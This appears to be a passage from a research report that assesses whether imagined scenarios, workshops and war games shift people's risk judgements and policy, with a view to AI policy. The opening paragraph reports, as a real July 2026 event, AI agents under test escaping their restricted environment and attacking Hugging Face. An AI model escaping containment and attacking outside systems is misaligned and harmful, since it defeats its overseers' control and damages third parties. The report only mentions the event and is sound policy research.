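Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) provides the most recent evidence, from focus groups of American conservatives and liberals who reacted to messages about AI. In late July 2026, Engagious told participants to take catastrophic risks seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious instead described a real attack from July, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and Engagious reports that the account had a "sizable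 persuasive effect", including among conservatives.

This fits what the sceptical forecasters had said three years earlier about preferring demonstrations to theory. But the evidence is weak, because Engagious doesn't report the number of participants or any scores, and it changed other parts of the script between the two rounds. For instance, the August script included an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. The test also looks like commissioned campaign research, though Engagious names no client. It wanted to find a message that builds support for regulation, and it calls the optimistic case for AI the "opposition script".

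Participants in the first round had supported all six proposed policies, such as government tests of AI systems and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. The account of the attack may therefore have made them more afraid without greatly changing what they wanted the government to do.

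## Experiments on how scenarios alter probability and investment judgements

The account of the Hugging Face attack gave Engagious' focus groups new information. But a scenario can make a danger seem more likely even without new information, because imagining an event sometimes has that effect. The evidence for this comes from outside AI, mostly from experiments in which researchers controlled what people imagined or read.

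### Imagining an event can make it seem likelier

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked some students to imagine Jimmy Carter winning the upcoming 1976 US presidential election and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. The first of the two experiments had 97 participants. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined Ford winning did, although they had received no new information about either candidate.

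Earlier researchers had found a similar effect when people explained how a hypothetical event could happen. They thought that working out the causes made the event more believable. Carroll suggested a simpler explanation, the "availability heuristic", which is people's tendency to judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can bring it to mind. Participants in a scenario workshop can both work out causes and picture events.

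Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) tested whether imagining an event also changes behaviour. In some experiments, people imagined winning a contest or being arrested, and afterwards believed more strongly that it could happen to them. In another, householders who imagined watching and enjoying cable television were more likely to ask for a free week's trial, and later to subscribe, than those who received information about it.

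This study is one of the closest to a comparison of workshops and written scenarios, because it compares imagining with being informed and measures real purchases. But imagining a pleasant evening may have made people want cable television more without changing their beliefs, and an official considering compulsory tests for AI models would not be imagining something as enjoyable.

In a later experiment, Gregory and two other colleagues had some people imagine an unpleasant event, being in a car accident, and others imagine something irrelevant. Participants later took a telephone call from what they thought was a consumer group doing a survey. Those who had imagined the accident agreed more with statements about traffic safety. The disguised call makes it less likely that they were just being polite to the experimenters.

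Other psychologists have since found that events seem more likely to people who have imagined them, and that imagining them repeatedly strengthens the effect. But there seems to be no large modern replication of the 1978 or 1982 experiments, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If the effect depends on how easily people can picture an event, it should be weaker for the stranger AI risks. If our deputy director struggles to picture AI agents taking over factories, she may even take that difficulty as a sign that it can't happen.

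### When a story seems likelier than its ending

Two events together can't be more probable than either one alone. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often judge otherwise, a mistake known as the conjunction error. Their participants included professional forecasters tested at a congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Many of these forecasters had used scenarios in their work.

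One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. The second group's average was more than three times as high, although both events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone. The table shows the averages (geometric means) for this and two similar pairs of questions. Each person saw only one version.

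| Outcome in 1983 | Who judged it | Outcome alone | Outcome plus a possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% (an earthquake in California) |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend relations | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% (an invasion of Poland) |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% (a dramatic rise in oil prices) |

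The added event seems to raise the estimate by supplying a reason for the outcome. In another test, 58% of students thought a man chosen at random was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. Only 29% made this mistake when the question made a second, unrelated man the one over 55, so that age no longer helped explain the heart attack.

Some critics argue that people may take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", in which case rating the more detailed story as more probable is not a logical error. In support of this view, people do this much less often when researchers ask how many people or cases out of a given number fit each description.

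Tversky and Kahneman had tried to rule out a misunderstanding by having students bet on sequences of rolls of a coloured die, without using the word "probability". One sequence was the same as another with an extra roll added at the front, so whenever it won, the shorter one won too. Even so, 65% of those playing for real money and 62% of those playing hypothetically chose the longer sequence. The critics' wording can still help a facilitator, who could ask, "Out of 100 countries like this one, in how many would the whole story come true?"

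Suppose that our deputy director reads a scenario with five steps and gives each one an 80% chance, provided that the previous steps have happened. The chance that the whole scenario comes true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33%. She should therefore expect at least one step to fail, even though each seemed likely. *Burdensome Details*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this point to futurists. It gives the example of an imagined prediction about an arms race and asks how anyone knows that the other country will be China.

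The sceptical forecasters who stressed that extinction requires many separate steps were making the same argument, but it can also mislead. Suppose a sceptic considers five steps separately, gives each a 50% chance, and multiplies them to get about 3%. That estimate is too low if the first step would make the others much more likely. If the first step has a 50% chance and each later step has a 90% chance given the steps before it, the answer is again about 33%.

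A low probability for one story does not mean its ending is equally unlikely, because other events could lead to the same outcome. If there is a 10% chance that a different chain of events, which cannot occur alongside the first, leads to the same crisis, the total risk rises from 33% to 43%. Critics of AI 2027 can fairly call its single detailed path improbable, but superintelligent AI could still arrive by another one.

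### Canada breaks up on paper

Consultants sell scenario exercises as a cure for overconfidence, since clients have to imagine how they might be wrong. According to the economics website Econlib (2006), the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested scenarios on political experts by having them imagine various ways Canada might disintegrate and various futures for the Japanese economy.

Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they must if exactly one outcome will happen. Afterwards, the experts rated every outcome as more likely, and for Canada the average total was 158%. An expert might imagine Quebec leaving, the Maritime provinces staying close to Ontario, and Alberta exploring closer ties with the United States. Each development seems plausible while she is thinking about it. Tetlock thought that vivid stories made it hard to keep the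 other possibilities in mind, so experts raised the probability of one outcome without lowering the rest.

Tetlock divided experts into "foxes", who are open-minded, and "hedgehogs", who reason from one big theory. Foxes usually forecast better, but in these exercises the foxes who specialised in the topic made the biggest errors. Hedgehogs scoffed at the odd stories and stayed closer to their original estimates.

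The hedgehogs' resistance probably did not reflect better reasoning. In a separate study of professional observers of world politics, *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2017) found that those with strong theories and a preference for closure were more likely to reject the idea that history could easily have gone differently. Such people resist far-fetched scenarios but may also dismiss an accurate warning.

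In the As-If Machine experiments, by contrast, co-writing tended to have more effect on people who knew less about the topic. The two results may be compatible, because those experiments measured closeness and policy attitudes, not probabilities. Specialists can also add convincing details to each story, as Tetlock's experts may have done. An AI engineer in a workshop might do the same, or use her knowledge to find flaws in the story.

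The experts also gave higher probabilities to events that then did not happen. This is weaker evidence against the method than the total of 158%, which would be wrong whatever happened. Because Canada stayed together, any exercise about its break-up was likely to look bad in hindsight, though the same exercise might have looked wise if Quebec had left.

Most surveys of workshop participants would miss probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Suppose our deputy director starts with a 95% chance of no national AI crisis in the next five years, a 4% chance of one caused by an accident and a 1% chance of one caused by criminals. After an afternoon of detailed stories, she gives 90%, 20% and 10%, which add up to 120%. An organiser who asks only about criminals will record a tenfold rise in concern.

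Asking about all three outcomes would reveal that her probabilities add up to more than 100%. Scaling them down to total 100% would not fully solve the problem, because her estimate for criminals would still have risen, to 8.3%. She may have had good reason to raise it if the session made her notice a real weakness she had overlooked, but the vividness of the stories could have produced the same number. An organiser who relies on vividness to persuade sceptics is using a method that would also persuade them of a risk that isn't real.

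### Poker chips for ports and railways

Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, used a setting much closer to a real decision. They held one-day workshops in the US at a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal agency. The organisers chose participants for their knowledge of the region, including chief executives of transport firms, managers at large companies and government planners.

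The project had prepared four scenarios in advance using the two-axes method, so the experts did not write them. At each workshop, the researchers divided the experts at random among three or four scenarios, while making sure every group had a similar mix of organisations. Each expert read a brochure about one scenario, watched a video about it and discussed it in a facilitated group. The experts then voted on possible investments, such as highways and rail lines, by distributing 100 points in poker chips and vetoing one to three investments as wasteful. Afterwards, they heard about the other scenarios and compared the results.

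The head of the host agency told the participating experts that the agency would consider their views in its planning for the next 30 years. Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi (2016) also stress in *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, an article for managers, that the scenarios were "not mere demonstrations". But the experts only gave advice and were not accountable for it. The researchers measured the experts' recommendations with anonymous questionnaires and did not trace what the agencies later built.

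At the port, experts changed 288 of 404 judgements after working with a single scenario. Even a slight loss of confidence counted as a change, and people who answer the same detailed questions twice often give somewhat different answers. There was no comparison group that skipped the workshop, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 288 changes the scenario caused.

When judgements changed, they tended to move in line with the group's scenario. When a group had found an investment useful in its scenario, 63% of the changed judgements became more favourable, compared with 47% of all changed judgements. When it had found an investment wasteful, 69% became less favourable, compared with 53% overall.

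One would expect this if people judge a policy by how well it would work in the future they have just spent a morning discussing. If so, whoever hands out a single scenario influences which measures look sensible. But the result is partly circular, because the experts' votes determined which investments counted as useful. An expert who had just voted for a rail line would naturally recommend it in the questionnaire, and the group's discussion may have influenced both answers.

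The experts were less likely to change the judgements they had been surest of. At the state department, they changed 36% of these after one scenario, compared with about 73% of their other judgements. Phadnis and colleagues acknowledge that the study's design could have produced this pattern. Someone who starts at the highest level of confidence can move in only one direction, and if changes in both directions are equally common, this limit alone would cut 73% to about 36%. The design could therefore explain the whole difference, so the result may not mean that confident sceptics are especially hard to move.

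### Whether contrasting scenarios protect people

Scenario planners reply that a single vivid story may mislead people, but several contrasting ones keep any one from dominating people's thinking and remind them how uncertain the future is. Ordinary forecasts do leave out a lot. Cato Unbound's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011) points out that The Economist's preview of 2011 contained no hint of the uprisings in the Arab world or the tsunami in Japan.

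If contrasting scenarios worked mainly by making people humbler, their confidence should fall. Phadnis and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with contradictory results. In Paul Schoemaker's experiment, which had no control group, business students gave wider ranges for forecasts such as market share after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less confident. In Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek's experiment, psychology students forecast such things as Chicago's murder rate five decades ahead, and those who had used one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group.

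In the port workshop, the experts' average confidence hardly changed after they compared all the scenarios, rising from 81.1% to 81.4%. They had changed 198 of the 285 judgements behind that average, but gains in confidence about some investments offset losses about others. Seeing contrasting scenarios did not make these experts noticeably more cautious overall.

Scenarios may have made experts' investment recommendations more flexible. At a federal agency, 27 experts chose among four ways of investing in each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. The least flexible option was to commit to specific projects, and the most flexible was to set aside money without saying what it would pay for. After a scenario workshop, the share of recommendations for the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50%, while the share for the second most flexible option rose from 12% to 23%.

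The researchers treated the 351 pairs of answers as independent, although each expert supplied 13 of them, so their significance tests overstate how certain the result is. The questionnaire also drew attention to each option's flexibility, which may have hinted at the answer the organisers hoped for. Half of the final recommendations were still for the least flexible option, perhaps because American roads and railways would need repairs whatever happened.

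For AI, a flexible measure might be a law that lets a ministry require safety tests once models reach a certain capability level. Our deputy director could support it without deciding how likely a catastrophe is, just as she could support the "no-regret" measures from RAND's exercises. Contrasting scenarios might disappoint an organiser who wants an immediate halt to AI development, because they could lead participants to prefer flexible measures.

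*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports the clearest result in favour of scenario planning. In an experiment with 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are described in terms of gains or losses. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. But Phadnis and colleagues note that the students rated the quality of their own decisions, so higher scores could reflect satisfaction with the method. The result also may not apply to officials, who, unlike the students, have to defend their choices to a minister.

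Tetlock's exercises are the main evidence against the reply, because his experts considered many different futures and their probabilities became less coherent. The transport workshops do not contradict this, since the researchers asked about investments and not about the probability of each scenario. Imagining four futures may help a person find a policy that works in most of them but make them worse at judging how likely each one is. If so, an organiser who measures success by how far participants raise their estimate of AI risk is relying on a judgement that the method makes less reliable.

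In the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, participants received less than an hour of training a year in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. According to *Better forecasting*, there is limited evidence that teaching people about their biases helps, and this training is a rare exception. The scenario version covered drivers and best and worst cases. As a safeguard, it also taught forecasters that their probabilities for all the options must add up to 100%, a rule Tetlock's experts had failed to follow.

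In Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020), Tetlock and Peter Scoblic still recommend using scenarios. They suggest writing several and attaching clusters of forecasting questions to each, so that the answers give early signs of which future is coming. The Metaculus workshop on AI did something similar.

Contrasting scenarios also need to leave the audience something to do. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* suggests that some exercises fail because managers who find a threat stressful may play it down and carry on as before. An exercise that focuses sharply on bad futures without finding an acceptable alternative can set off the same reaction and leave them more attached to their current strategy. This is a diagnosis rather than an experimental result, but it would apply to an official who works through four AI disaster scenarios without finding any measure her ministry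 has the power to take.

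## Shell, Mont Fleur, Exercise Cygnus and a Taiwan war game: what happened to decisions

The experiments measured what people said or recommended soon after reading or imagining something. To find out whether scenarios change what governments and companies do, we have to rely on case histories. Four are especially instructive: Shell's scenarios before the 1973 oil shock, the Mont Fleur scenarios in South Africa, the British pandemic exercise Cygnus, and a war game that members of the US Congress played in 2023. None was about AI or had a comparison group.

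### When a scenario deserves credit

To judge a claim that a scenario changed a decision, it helps to ask what the decision makers intended beforehand and what they did differently afterwards. It also helps to ask who credits the scenario, whether they gain by doing so, and what else could explain the change.

Suppose our deputy director's ministry makes testing of new AI models compulsory three months after her workshop. If a draft from before the workshop already contains the rule, the workshop can at most have sped it up. If the earlier draft left testing to the companies, and a memo written the week after the workshop cites the scenario as the reason for the change, the claim that the workshop led to the rule is much stronger. That claim is weaker if an AI model also caused a public scandal that week.

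Famous cases need extra scrutiny because people retell the story of an exercise when its warning comes true. If organisations run 1,000 exercises and 2% of their warnings come true for whatever reason, 20 exercises will look prescient and few people will study the other 980.

### Why Shell's managers ignored the first scenarios

Pierre Wack, who led Shell's scenario work for most of the 1970s, describes an early failure in *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985), the first of his two Harvard Business Review articles about that work. In 1971, his team showed top management four futures. In one, business carried on as expected. In the other three, respectively, oil-producing governments tripled their tax take, the world economy grew at half the expected rate, and coal and nuclear power took customers from oil. Each scenario was consistent and came with figures, but the managers could not base any decision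 on the scenarios.

Wack did not think the managers were afraid of uncertainty. They regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on exploration that might find nothing, but they had geological theory and similar rock formations to guide them. The scenarios listed uncertainties without giving managers any way to judge them.

The planners therefore studied what each oil-producing country would want. They expected Iran's reserves to start shrinking after about five years, when Iran would gain more by raising prices than by pumping more oil. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but would soon earn more than it could usefully spend. No major exporter had both ample reserves and a use for all the money. The planners concluded that producers would restrict supply, though they did not know exactly when.

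### Starting from what managers believed

In September 1972, the planners presented six new scenarios in two families. The first family described a disruption in oil supply. The second started from the managers' belief that there would be enough oil and described what would have to happen for this to be true.

One of these optimistic futures needed three "miracles". Oil companies would have to make huge discoveries in every region at once. Producers would have to pump as much as consumers wanted, even though inflation would erode the money they earned. And the world would have to avoid wars and accidents, because the oil system would have no spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff gave each region a 30% chance of yielding enough oil. If there were only three regions and their discoveries were independent, the chance of success in all of them would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

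This uses the sceptical AI forecasters' argument about many separate steps against optimists. An AI workshop could do the same by asking sceptics to list everything that has to go right for the future they expect. The method is fair because a sceptic may find that her future needs only one plausible condition, such as a long slowdown in AI progress.

According to Wack, this got the attention of top managers, who decided to use scenario planning in Shell's central offices and larger national companies, and to informally warn the governments of oil-consuming countries. The next tier of managers attended unusually long meetings and seemed to appreciate them, but in the following months no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on what they had heard. An organiser who had only a feedback survey from those meetings would have considered them a great success.

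Wack set out to change how each manager saw the world. His 1973 scenarios treated the disruption as certain. He added two "phantom" scenarios in which it came five or 15 years late, so that managers could see how much they would regret preparing too early. He told exploration managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and refiners that their industry would soon grow slowly. These scenarios were much less open-ended than the four equally plausible futures that many workshops now produce, citing Shell as their model.

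Some of the persuasion was also less gentle than Wack's article suggests. *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (Turnbull, 2022) describes a retreat at a French monastery where Wack and his colleague Ted Newland set out to frustrate senior executives for four or five days, hoping the rising tension would make them more receptive. Our deputy director would probably leave a retreat run this way.

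### What Shell did before the embargo

In its anniversary book, Shell (2013) claims that the 1973 scenarios brought gains "running into the billions of dollars", because the company sold refineries and other installations or chose not to replace them. Crediting the scenarios with these gains would require earlier plans showing that Shell had intended to keep or replace those refineries.

Other accounts give more modest examples. strategy+business's *The man who saw the future* reports that Shell began cutting waste during 1972 and early 1973, though some managers resisted. According to Economics Online's *The 1973 Oil Crisis and Shell's Scenario Planning*, refinery coordinator Jan Choufoer used the scenarios to win support for making more light fuels, which customers would find harder to replace. Wack adds that Shell gave its national companies more independence, but he does not say whether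 this happened before October 1973.

Arab oil producers imposed their embargo that month, and Wack writes that it convinced any managers who still had doubts. Wilkinson and Kupers, who had both worked at Shell, agree in *Living in the Futures* (2013) that the embargo left no question about the scenarios' relevance. They also report that Shell's top management largely ignored the scenarios of the 1980s. The planners responded by interviewing executives about their concerns before writing anything. One head of the team held more than 100 interviews of three or four hours each.

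In the best-documented case, a scenario seems to have persuaded Shell to make a bad decision. Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, explains that coal and nuclear energy grew strongly in one of Shell's 1971 scenarios. In 1973, Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a new type of nuclear reactor. Jimmy Davidson, then Shell's head of planning, later recalled that his team's work had "resulted directly" in Shell's investments in coal and nuclear power. Shell eventually concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably, and its partner bought out its share in 1981. Jefferson was Shell's chief economist from 1974, so he was close to these events and had little reason to invent a costly mistake.

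Shell's famous forecast was also less accurate than its reputation suggests. Jefferson reports that the highest oil price in the January 1973 scenarios was $6.15 a barrel, while strategy+business describes a warning of up to $10 and gives the actual price in 1975 as $13. The planners expected the disruption in 1975, during negotiations with the producers. They were right about its direction and cause, but the disruption came two years earlier than they expected and raised prices much more than their January figures suggested.

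### Historians against the company's account

Fosbrook (2017) argues in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* that scenarios gained legitimacy through the growing "thought leadership" industry, in which companies came to rely on charismatic experts. Turnbull reports that Fosbrook also questions whether Wack's work affected Shell's operations. Turnbull thinks this goes too far, because Wack's papers show that his forecasts influenced the company. But Turnbull gives the most detail about influence on the British government, which Shell warned about a coming oil crisis and encouraged to save energy.

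Historian Jenny Andersson's *Ghost in a Shell* (2021) argues that Shell used its scenarios to persuade its managers, Western governments and the public that multinational oil companies still had an essential role. She also points out that economic historians paid by Shell wrote the official company history, which helped turn the scenarios into a global brand. If she is right, Shell's warnings were partly lobbying. AI companies that brief Congress about possible disasters have a similar interest in what politicians conclude.

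Shell's rivals make it even harder to give the scenarios all the credit. Turnbull notes that other oil companies also warned governments about shortages. strategy+business credits the scenarios with helping Shell rise from a weak position to become one of the industry's two leaders, but the other, Exxon, did not have Wack's team.

The evidence that the scenarios made a difference is therefore strongest for how Shell planned, what it told governments and its nuclear investment, and weaker for the billions it says it gained from refineries. Specialists, not Shell's managers, wrote the scenarios and spent years adapting them to what managers believed, so the most famous success in scenario planning provides little evidence on whether officials should write their own.

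### Mont Fleur and South Africa's future ministers

Mont Fleur is the main case in which future decision makers wrote the scenarios themselves. In 1991, South Africa's white government was negotiating the end of apartheid with the African National Congress (ANC) and other parties. According to Reos Partners, the economist Pieter le Roux was asked to organise another conference on the economy, but decided to try something different. He consulted members of the ANC and the rival Pan Africanist Congress, and put together a team of 22 that included public officials, academics, trade unionists and business people.

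Adam Kahane, who then worked in Shell's scenario department, ran the meetings. In a first-hand account published by Berrett-Koehler, he writes that le Roux and the political scientist Vincent Maphai chose Shell's method to help emerging national leaders discuss the transition. The Daily Maverick reports that Shell and Germany's Friedrich Ebert Foundation supported the project.

The group first met in September 1991 at Mont Fleur, near Stellenbosch. According to Thought Leader, they settled on four scenarios that November, consulted others until March 1992, and then began to spread the results. They also presented their work to selected cabinet ministers. *The Mont Fleur Scenarios* (Deeper News, 1992) reports that a national newspaper published the scenarios in July 1992.

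The four stories looked ahead to 2002. Mind Tools, a management training site, notes that they had little research or quantification behind them.

| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Ostrich | The government reaches no settlement and minority rule continues |
| Lame Duck | A settlement leads to a slow and indecisive transition |
| Icarus | A new government takes power quickly but spends more than the economy can support |
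| Flight of the Flamingos | A new government follows sustainable policies, with inclusive growth and democracy |

The Icarus scenario matters most for the claim about economic policy. ANC members helped write a story in which their own side won power and then ruined the economy with popular policies. Some of them may have persuaded themselves by writing it, as people did by improvising speeches in Janis and King's experiments.

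Two of them later had the power to act on it. Trevor Manuel became finance minister in 1996, and Tito Mboweni became governor of the central bank in 1999. In 1996 the government adopted a cautious economic programme that aimed to cut the budget deficit. Manuel later said that this policy did not come directly from Mont Fleur, but that a fair amount of it went back there. On taking office, Mboweni assured an audience that South Africa was not Icarus. Both men had remembered the scenarios for years, far longer than any of the experiments lasted. In the Mail & Guardian, Kahane also lists Derek Keys as a participant. Keys was finance minister under both the last white president and Nelson Mandela.

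This testimony is better than most because it comes from people who made the decisions. But a politician may use a well-known story to explain a choice he made for other reasons. Manuel and Mboweni had good reason to reassure investors, and Kahane later made a career of running such workshops.

The ANC's economic policy clearly changed. In early 1990, Mandela was still promising to nationalise the mines and banks. He later said that conversations at the World Economic Forum in Davos in early 1992 had changed his mind, and these took place before the public had heard of Icarus. Ansari describes two broader explanations for the shift. One is that South Africa's leaders had little choice, because the country needed to keep scarce capital and attract foreign investment. The other is that international financial institutions and business won ANC members over by drawing them into discussions of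 economic policy. Mont Fleur could have been part of the second process, since it brought ANC economists together with business people and had support from an oil company.

South Africa had other scenario projects besides Mont Fleur. Foresight for Development's *Scenarios of change in South Africa* describes an earlier one by Clem Sunter of the mining company Anglo American, who made his "High Road" and "Low Road" futures widely available in 1986 and presented them to the ANC's leaders. Financial companies sponsored others in the early 1990s.

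A historian could test the claim further by comparing Manuel's and Mboweni's speeches and drafts from 1991 to 1994 with those of colleagues in the ANC's economics department who did not go to Mont Fleur. If the colleagues became cautious just as quickly, the workshop probably made little difference. If Manuel and Mboweni moved toward caution earlier or further, the case for the workshop's influence would be stronger, though they may have accepted the invitation because they were already more open to compromise.

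### Exercise Cygnus and the lessons Britain accepted

In October 2016, more than 950 people from British government departments, the health service, local emergency forums and prisons spent three days responding to an imaginary influenza pandemic. Public Health England, which ran the exercise, set it in the pandemic's seventh week, when the country had bought a vaccine but not yet received it. Ministers and officials mostly played themselves and held mock meetings of the government's crisis committee.

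The agency concluded in its report that Britain's plans and capacity were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. It recorded 22 detailed lessons, including that the government needed to work out how social care would cope if many more people needed it and which laws it would have to relax in an emergency.

In early 2017, a committee under Prime Minister Theresa May agreed on a programme to improve readiness, and officials set up a board to oversee it. One result meets the test for crediting a scenario quite well. The exercise had identified the need for an emergency bill, and officials later drafted one for an influenza pandemic. The government used this draft as a starting point for the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed within days in March 2020.

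Most of the other lessons were still unfinished in June 2020, when Covid-19 had already killed tens of thousands of people in Britain. Officials counted only eight of the 22 as complete. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found in its first report, *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024), that governments had not learned enough from past exercises and outbreaks. Part of the pandemic work had also stopped while officials prepared for a possible no-deal Brexit.

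These officials already accepted that a pandemic was a serious risk, and the government had for years ranked pandemic influenza among the gravest threats to the country. The officials took part, agreed with the lessons and had the authority to act, but they lost their staff to a more urgent problem. An AI exercise that fully convinced our deputy director could also fail if her minister gave her team another job the next month.

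Carrying out all 22 lessons would not have been enough either. The inquiry criticised Britain for preparing for the wrong pandemic, because its plans focused on influenza and on coping with its effects more than on stopping a disease from spreading. Cygnus reinforced this focus by starting in the seventh week of its simulated pandemic. Participants practised managing a health service under extreme pressure, but did not practise deciding in the first fortnight whether to test travellers or trace contacts. RAND's AI exercises also start late, though the sessions that include backcasting partly make up for this.

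### Congress and the Taiwan war game

The House select committee on China played its first Taiwan war game in April 2023, three years before the game with AI-enabled cyberattacks. An Associated Press reporter watched, and VOA published the account. The game was set in 2027, and the lawmakers played advisers to the US president. Staff from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, played China, and a retired general played the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

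Mike Gallagher, the committee's Republican chairman, told his colleagues at the start that he hoped they would come away with a sense of urgency and a belief that Congress could pass laws to make peace across the Taiwan Strait more likely. Few organisers state their aims so clearly, which makes it easier to judge whether the game met them.

In the game, China blockaded Taiwan and then attacked. After three days of fighting, the United States had used up its very long-range missiles. Its allies stayed out of the war, partly because American economic measures against China had alienated them. The lawmakers had no direct line to China's leaders and had to send messages through American business executives. In the discussion afterwards, the lawmakers said the United States needed more missiles, economic penalties prepared in advance, and agreement with its allies.

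About five weeks later, the committee adopted ten recommendations on Taiwan. They included building up long-range missiles, speeding up the delivery of weapons Taiwan had already ordered, and planning economic penalties with allies. The annual defence act that became law in December 2023 provided for a training programme for Taiwan's forces and for military cooperation on cybersecurity, both in line with what the committee wanted.

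The war game looks less successful given what the members already intended, because the committee could have written most of its recommendations without playing. The House had set up the committee in January 2023 to examine competition with China, and Gallagher had already called for arming Taiwan faster. Congress had authorised up to $2 billion a year in military grants for Taiwan in December 2022. In January 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies published the results of its own Taiwan war games, in which American forces usually ran out of long-range anti-ship missiles within a week.

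The game may still have helped members choose priorities or agree across party lines. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, shared Gallagher's aim of deterring an attack. The organisers could have tested the game's effect by asking each member to rank 20 possible measures the day before and the day after. If missiles had risen from eighth place to first, the later recommendation would be much better evidence that the game influenced members.

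### Participation, power and follow-up

| Case | Who made the scenario | Power of the audience | Follow-up | Best-supported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell, 1971–73 | Specialists inside the company | Ran the company | The same planners revised the scenarios for years | Warnings to governments and a nuclear investment |
| Mont Fleur, 1991–92 | The participants | Some had little at first but a great deal later | Presentations and a newspaper publication | Ministers' statements that it influenced them |
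| Cygnus, 2016 | A health agency, with officials choosing the responses | Ministers and officials could act directly | A board, whose work partly stalled | A draft emergency law; eight of 22 lessons complete by June 2020 |
| Taiwan game, 2023 | A think tank, with lawmakers choosing the responses | Could propose and vote on laws | Ten recommendations about five weeks later | Possibly clearer priorities among existing ideas |

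The degree of participation does not predict which exercises led to action. Shell's managers had the least part in writing their scenarios, yet Shell made one of the clearest decisions. Mont Fleur's participants had the most control and gave the most personal testimony, but that exercise's link to policy is the hardest to isolate. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of participation from the effects of power and follow-up, particularly since people remember these cases partly because of what happened afterwards.

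Follow-up seems to matter more. *Four decades of business scenarios*, a review by a veteran futurist, found that scenarios influenced company decisions when the team that made them stayed together to carry them out. That fits Shell, where the planners stayed, and Cygnus, where staff moved to other work. But causation could run the other way, because a company is more likely to keep a scenario team whose advice it already values.

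Of the four cases, only Shell's clearly involved an audience that doubted the danger at first. Many Shell managers expected oil demand to keep growing and did not want to stop building refineries. Wack's team had years of access to these managers, studied their assumptions, and then had an actual oil crisis to support its case. An organiser who has one afternoon with a sceptical AI executive has none of these advantages.

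Cygnus offers a simple way to measure what happens after an AI exercise. A year after RAND's European game, for example, a researcher could ask each government which preparations on the players' list it had assigned to a named official, which it had funded and which it had finished, then check whether any were already under way before the game.
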